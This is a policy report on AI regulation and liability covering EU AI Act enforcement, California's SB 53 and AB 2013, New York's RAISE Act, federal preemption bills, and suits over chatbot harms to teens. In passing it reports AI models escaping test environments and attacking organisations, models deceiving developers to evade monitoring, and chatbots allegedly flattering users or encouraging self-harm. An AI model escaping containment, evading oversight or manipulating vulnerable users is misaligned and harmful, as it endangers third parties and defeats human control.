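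Reports also differ on how many companies received them. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received questions about copyright and training data alone. But the Commission gave "more than thirty" as the overall number on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October Virkkunen said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. Her figures fit the Commission's total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients.

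The copyright questions went to companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market. Monitoring is hardest for publishers of open-weight models, who have to rely on public reports and whatever users choose to share.

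The Commission may next open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests in which it unexpectedly had internet access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), it had asked how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the two firms had since changed their risk assessments, and it received the replies on 24 November.

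The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts models used for research and development before release, and some lawyers argue that this covers models under test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission's guidelines partly support the official's view, since they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and expect providers to manage systemic risks throughout it. But a company normally becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, so the question may end up in court.

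### What a recall can mean

If a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the strongest options are restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market, or recalling it. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

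The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. A company that hosts a model can do all of this by switching the model off.

The publisher of an open-weight model can comply with a withdrawal order by deleting its own download page. It may have no right to stop others from sharing the file, because its licence allows redistribution, as the open-source exemption requires. A recall could amount to little more than a public notice, a corrected version and a request to delete the old one, which people could ignore. The Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to take a product out of use, so a provider might satisfy a recall order by making a serious attempt, even if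 most copies survived.

The Commission would also struggle to find anyone else it could order to act. When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the Commission regards the developer as the provider, not the hub. Someone who publishes a quantised copy has done no further training, so they do not meet the one-third test. The AI Office could send Hugging Face a notice about the copies, like the notice about DeepSeek's app that Apple and Google turned down. European companies that have built products on the model are easier to find and have customers to lose, so many would probably replace it. Someone using the model privately at home would have no duty to delete it.

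The Act therefore has the most influence on an open-weight model before release. A provider with business in Europe has to test a systemic-risk model and reduce its risks before releasing it, and the Commission can object while the weights are still private. A Chinese laboratory with no European income has less incentive to comply, because the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine.

### Too slow or too heavy

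Critics who find enforcement too slow point to the year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission before August urging it to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She also warned that only about 35 people work on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the most capable models. A Commission official said the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. As of early December 2026, it had not fined any model provider under the Act.

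In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. They called the rules unclear and a threat to innovation, and said the Code went further than the law. The Commission refused to pause the general-purpose rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission later agreed to postpone a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU also faces pressure from President Trump, who has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies.

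The Commission has not been especially slow since it gained its powers in August. It sent its first requests within three weeks, and formal proceedings in December would come after four months. It also opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months, and these produced no fines in the first year. The delay over training summaries is harder to excuse, because that duty had applied for a year before anyone could enforce it.

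Whether the rules are too heavy depends on the duty. The Apertus and SmolLM summaries are good evidence that the training summary is manageable, but not evidence of how heavy the Article 55 duties are, because neither project has to meet them. A laboratory may also withhold a summary for reasons that have little to do with the work involved. It may want to keep its data sources from competitors, or fear that an honest summary would help future plaintiffs, as Meta's mention of Books3 did. Small open developers face this legal risk too.

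## California's and New York's laws on frontier developers and training data

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so the nearest American counterparts to the EU's rules are state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from very large models. The state's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of any size to describe their training data. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies SB 53. Illinois has passed a similar law.

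### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

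The law deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may therefore fall outside the definition, although this is one of the more likely ways to misuse an open-weight model.

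Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they test for dangerous capabilities and decide whether to release a model. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

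Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include catastrophic harm and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

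Only the state's attorney general can sue over these duties, and only large developers can be sued. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish and report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

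Whistleblower protection applies to frontier developers of any size. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. These employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the law. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Whistleblower protection may be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders have few other ways to learn that a company is ignoring its own framework.

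### New York's changes

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

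According to Mondaq, the original also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model with similar capabilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause mattered for open-weight models because distillation is one way for a laboratory with less money to catch up. The clause does not appear in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill introduced that January.

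The bill is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator keeps a list of large developers, charges them for its costs and can add reporting requirements. But the bill has no whistleblower section, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

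### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights fits this definition, so a developer above the threshold must publish its transparency report by the day it uploads them. A large developer must also follow its framework when deciding whether to release the weights. Neither law bans open release or requires government approval for it.

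The laws have less effect once a model's weights are released. The security part of a framework covers only unreleased weights. Unauthorised modification of a model can be a reportable incident, but an open licence authorises people to modify it. The developer would still have to report catastrophic harm from its model, though it might learn of the harm from news reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul's memorandum on signing New York's original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified to describe the limits of its own knowledge. This suggests that she expected the reporting duty to continue after such a modification. The January bill does not include this wording, but it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible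 for the harm, which would help a publisher whose safeguards another person had removed.

### A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both laws now misses many of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's training trends in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.

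Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 80% of the American threshold and eight times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These are the company's duties for that model, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights:

| Duty | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks | No | No | Yes |
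| Report serious incidents | Encouraged, not required | No | Yes |
| Protect weights before release | No | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training data | Yes, under AB 2013 | No | Yes |

Another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training would bring the model to the American threshold, and any more would put it under SB 53 and RAISE. A company that wanted to avoid the safety duties could stop just short of the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but these laws would not require a competitor below the threshold to do so.

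California's whistleblower rules also protect staff who report catastrophic risks from a model below the threshold, if the company has already trained another model above it. These rules cover any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, whereas the publishing and reporting duties apply only to frontier models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more efficient training cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below the EU threshold as well.

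Earlier researchers worried that a fixed threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or deal with many models. Kaplan's figures weaken these forecasts, because he also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. But a threshold can cover many unremarkable models and still miss an efficient and dangerous one.

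### Measuring what a model can do

Compute still has an advantage as a first test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then use evaluations to decide what safeguards those models need. The EU comes closer to this approach than California because the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the EU's compute threshold, which no California agency can do under SB 53.

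A capability threshold would cover models that reach a certain score, however their developers trained them. Ho and colleagues built a statistical method that puts models on a single scale even if they were given different tests. Kaplan used a similar index to respond to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

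On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its later o3 scored 149, although their pretraining losses were almost identical. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers combining several checks, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident auditors. His objection to pretraining loss does not fully apply to SB 53, which at least counts the compute used in reinforcement learning.

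A developer learns a model's capability score only after paying for the training, and can train the model to do well or badly on particular tests. A high overall score is also weak evidence of whether a model can help with a biological weapon. But scores suit open-weight models unusually well, because anyone with the hardware can test a published model, while its training compute is often secret. Evaluators would also have to test versions they had fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since other people will do the same.

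From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, though the legislature would have to pass any change. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict their coverage more easily under a compute threshold, while outsiders can check it more easily under a capability threshold, which is a reason to use both.

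### AB 2013 and training data

AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. According to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, it covers generative systems released since January 2022 and made publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. Before release, the developer must post documentation on its website that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, and when the developer collected them. The documentation must also state whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

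A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a system for the public. The law firm Goodwin (2025) confirms that this includes individuals. A substantial modification is one that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it, which can include fine-tuning. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* warns that the law could therefore cover firms that fine-tune other companies' models.

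On its face, the law also covers a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model on 2,000 drawings and uploads the result. The duty concerns data "used by the developer", so the hobbyist would probably have to describe the drawings but not the original developer's training set, which they couldn't describe anyway. That might take an hour for an honest uploader with tidy records. Someone who only quantises a model adds no training data and probably changes too little to qualify. A merged model is harder to classify because it may behave quite differently from the originals, even though the person who made it used no data.

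AB 2013 contains no penalty. The attorney general could try to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. Because that law covers business practices, a hobbyist who earns nothing from a model is an unlikely target.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and publish statements against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument is weak because the law asks for a "high-level summary" and allows figures in general ranges.

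That wording also lets developers publish very little. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users, without naming most of the datasets. An author could not tell from these descriptions whether a company had trained on a particular book. The EU's template goes further by requiring a list of the main websites a developer scraped.

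### The contest in Washington

The technology industry has asked Congress to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb them without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

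In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already pre-empted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state laws. The argument is strong, because neither the president's action nor the commission's is a statute.

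In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a wide-ranging discussion draft. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 among those laws. The two then split the draft into separate bills and introduced its main safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act.

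| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Very large models, under the company's June framework |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, under the same framework |
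| Outside checks | Annual audits, with licensed organisations assessing the largest developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a model | The government can halt a dangerous deployment | A federal judge can, at the Commerce Department's request, if catastrophe is imminent |
| State laws | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports; a rewrite would keep stricter ones | Overrides state rules in the same areas |

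The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses open weights more directly than either state law. It defines deployment as they do, but also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already hosts a model therefore could not assume that its original assessment covers releasing the weights.

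The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. The model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore not be covered, however capable it was, unless Congress amended the law. AB 2013 would probably remain in force, because the bill's pre-emption clause does not mention training data.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The draft uses SB 53's minimums for casualties and the cost of damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Press accounts of the draft describe no separate rule for open weights.

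The imminence test works poorly for open weights. Before a developer publishes a model, the government may struggle to show that a catastrophe is imminent, because nobody else has the file yet. After publication, if someone is close to causing a catastrophe with a downloaded copy, a judge can suspend the developer's service but cannot suspend that copy.

Mowshowitz collects other objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, argues that the draft would stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but sees a case for limiting emergency powers if a president might abuse them against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to fear this, because the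 federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

The states' bargaining position has since improved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text of the revision was still unpublished.

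### Whether to spare small developers

According to its findings, SB 53 concentrates on large companies because the most advanced systems cause the most concern and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms behind the frontier. Compliance also has fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this argument about conflicting state rules at a December panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He warned that some services might withdraw from difficult states.

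But revenue measures a company's ability to pay, not the danger of its model. A well-funded laboratory that gives its models away could have little revenue and still release a model more capable than a rich competitor's hosted one. The same findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. Training is getting cheaper so quickly that this could happen within a few years.

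Some duties cost more than others, so lawmakers could apply only some of them to small developers. SB 53's basic transparency report is little more than a model card, a description of the model that many open developers already publish and a small laboratory could easily write. Evaluating whether a model could help someone make biological weapons takes specialists and money. If a small developer's model reached a dangerous level of capability, a public body could test it before release, which would protect people without bankrupting the developer. None of these laws or drafts provides for such public testing.

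### Someone who only holds a copy

SB 53 and RAISE place their duties on the people who train frontier models. They do not require a hobbyist or company that downloads one to write reports, report incidents or delete the model, even if the developer broke the law. The New York bill sets a daily penalty for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but only large frontier developers have to file one.

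Fine-tuning a model at home doesn't make someone a frontier developer. A person qualifies only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power themselves to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a hobbyist who uses 10²⁰ has used a millionth of that. It is less clear whether a company qualifies if it adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The total is above the threshold, and the definition counts the original training run, but someone else did most of the computing.

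AB 2013 likewise does not apply to private use, because it covers only systems made available to the public. Its duties can begin when someone who holds a model's weights uploads a fine-tuned version, but it requires them only to document the training data. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and publishes it with an accurate account of its training data has complied with AB 2013.

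## Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI over harm to users

California's and New York's laws on frontier developers concern disasters that could kill dozens of people, and families cannot sue under them. Someone who blames a chatbot for a single death has to rely on tort law, the general law of compensation for injuries. Families have brought such suits mainly against OpenAI and Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Several state governments have also sued.

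### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and spent much of his time with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot.

The defendants asked for the case to be dismissed. In deciding such a request, a judge must assume the complaint is true and consider only whether the law would then allow the claim. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, therefore contains no finding that the app contributed to Sewell's death.

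The most important question was whether a chatbot is a product. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. American courts apply this rule to cars and water heaters but generally not to words or ideas. Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and presented chatbots that stuttered and seemed to type like people.

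Conway counted the chatbots' human mannerisms as a design choice, even though a stutter, unlike an age check, is part of what a chatbot says. The companies also argued that the US Constitution protects users' right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expression.

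Conway also let the claims against Google continue. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and the specialised computing that Character.AI ran on. Conway said Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had only used technology like Google's that was already public.

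*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. No jury had considered the claims. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reads Conway's ruling as a sign that existing law can deal with harm from AI without new doctrines. The ruling supports this for a company that runs an app, but most of the alleged defects were in app features that a weights file doesn't have.

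### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, while the company's software flagged hundreds of his messages. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

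Raine is now one of several cases before a single California judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points in several courtrooms and does not indicate who is right.

Some lawsuits concern harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge let both cases continue because whether the chatbot caused her death is a different question from whether it caused his.

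On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that they hid safety warnings and told parents ChatGPT was safe. AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026) reports that he wants $10,000 for each violation and thinks the total could reach billions. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails.

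On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The same lawyers had prepared the complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing ChatGPT to flatter users so that they come to depend on it.

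The states want penalties and changes to how ChatGPT treats young people. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This demand goes well beyond the alleged injuries. The states had not proved their allegations when they filed. OpenAI told reporters that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

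### What a claimant has to prove

| Theory | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design caused the injury | Separating the design from the words |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Showing that someone would have acted on the warning |
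| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused the injury | Establishing a duty to prevent self-harm |
| Consumer protection | The company misled people or treated them unfairly; a private claimant must also show a resulting loss | Identifying which statement or practice misled people |

The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California juries can also find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, so they may compare the product with a safer version the company could have built.

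Causation may be the hardest element to prove, because people who die by suicide have often been ill or unhappy for several reasons. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media because he did not know about the chatbot. A claimant must show that the defect made a real difference, but not that the chatbot was the only cause. In a failure-to-warn claim, a parent who already knew the risks will usually lose. Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the risks.

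Florida negligence law does not normally require one person to prevent another's suicide. Conway found that the companies owed a duty because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. OpenAI is contesting a broader duty in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, arguing that it should not have to warn the authorities about violent threats as a psychotherapist must (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

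State governments can avoid part of this difficulty because, under most consumer-protection laws, an attorney general can seek penalties for misleading the public without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. These suits therefore threaten OpenAI more than their evidence about individual cases of harm would suggest. Families still need their own suits to seek compensation, because penalties generally go to the state.

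### What the companies changed, and when

| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Sewell's death had occurred, but Garcia had not yet sued | Character.AI's app loses its rating as suitable for 12-year-olds |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces more prompts towards crisis help and new limits for minors |
| Early August 2025 | Press reports of users' delusions | OpenAI adds break reminders |
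| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions several chatbot companies; Garcia and Adam's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
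| November to December 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI; 42 attorneys general write to AI companies | |
| January 2026 | The Character.AI settlements become public | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them about five weeks later. This is fairly good evidence that the suit, or the publicity it brought, hastened the launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would never have built the controls otherwise, because the company had introduced break reminders three weeks before the suit.

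Garcia's suit is a less obvious cause of Character.AI's limit on minors, which the company announced a year later, in October 2025. The company cited questions from regulators and the press, and lawmakers in California and Washington had acted that same month. But the suit had made Garcia a prominent witness, and she gave senators her account six weeks before the announcement (Garcia, 2025). A lawsuit can change a company indirectly by giving legislators a case to act on. Meta, which none of these suits named, also announced parental controls for its chatbots that October, which suggests that the whole industry was responding to broader pressure.

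Internal emails could show why each company acted, but settlements often keep such documents private. California courts normally exclude safety improvements made after an injury as evidence of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but they admit this evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines could therefore use the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible in April 2025.

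It is unclear whether the changes protect children. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification, months after OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. The allegation can still be true, because estimating an age doesn't verify it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the suits were probably not its only problem. A new company called Smirks and Pangs has agreed to buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence, if a judge approves. Together,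 these payments would cover about five months of losses. Buyers in such sales generally try to leave old claims behind, so people with pending suits may have to compete with other creditors for what is left. Garcia also sued Google, which could afford to pay.

### The same companion at home

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads a companion model from a model hub. A hobbyist fine-tuned it from a large company's open-weight model, and she runs it in a free app on her own computer. Over several months she becomes seriously ill. Her parents believe the companion caused her illness and look for someone to sue in the United States.

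The original developer has the most money, but it supplied only a weights file, so the parents could not complain about its age checks or reporting tools. They would have to argue that the model itself was defective, for example because its training made it flatter users and claim to be human. The developer would reply that the hobbyist had changed the model, and a maker is generally not liable for a product that someone else has substantially altered. Conway's remark about Google's public technology may also help the developer, though a downloadable weights file is much closer to a component than published research is. However, Nobel and colleagues argue that flaws from a model's architecture or training data are the creator's responsibility, because people downstream can do little about them.

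The hobbyist is closest to the alleged defect because they trained the model to behave as a devoted companion. Strict liability applies only to people in the business of supplying products, so the parents would have to prove negligence. It would be good evidence of negligence if the hobbyist had advertised the model to teenagers or removed its responses to talk of self-harm. The parents would first need to identify the person behind a username, who might live abroad and own very little.

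The hub would probably rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others upload. It is unsettled how far this protection covers model weights. A claim that the hub assisted the hobbyist would also be weak, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Twitter was not liable for an attack by people who used the same services as everyone else. Conway distinguished Google from Twitter because Google had tailored its services to Character.AI, whereas a hub usually offers every uploader the same page. Pending US proposals would make some companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

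The local app most resembles the product in Garcia's case, since it has an interface and could have warnings or an age check. If a company sells it as a companion for lonely people, the parents have a plausible design claim. A general program that runs any model is more like a media player, and its maker could argue that the harmful behaviour came from the model file. Many such programs are free volunteer projects with no company behind them.

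Even with a suitable defendant, the parents would need evidence, and hosted services keep a great deal of it. State governments say that Character.AI holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, including chats about self-harm, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). They object to its sale partly because the contract would not require the buyer to honour users' deletion requests. A model run at home creates no such archive for a company to sell or a claimant to demand.

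The parents may still find the conversations, because many local apps save them on the computer. If the girl deleted them, the parents have little to show a jury. The parents would also need the exact model file, the settings and the character description, which she might have written herself. With all of these, an expert could run the same model again, which is harder with a hosted model that the company has since replaced. But the developer never received her messages, so the parents could not show that it knew she was in danger. The Raines' claim relies heavily on that kind of knowledge.

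### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive establishes that software can be a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

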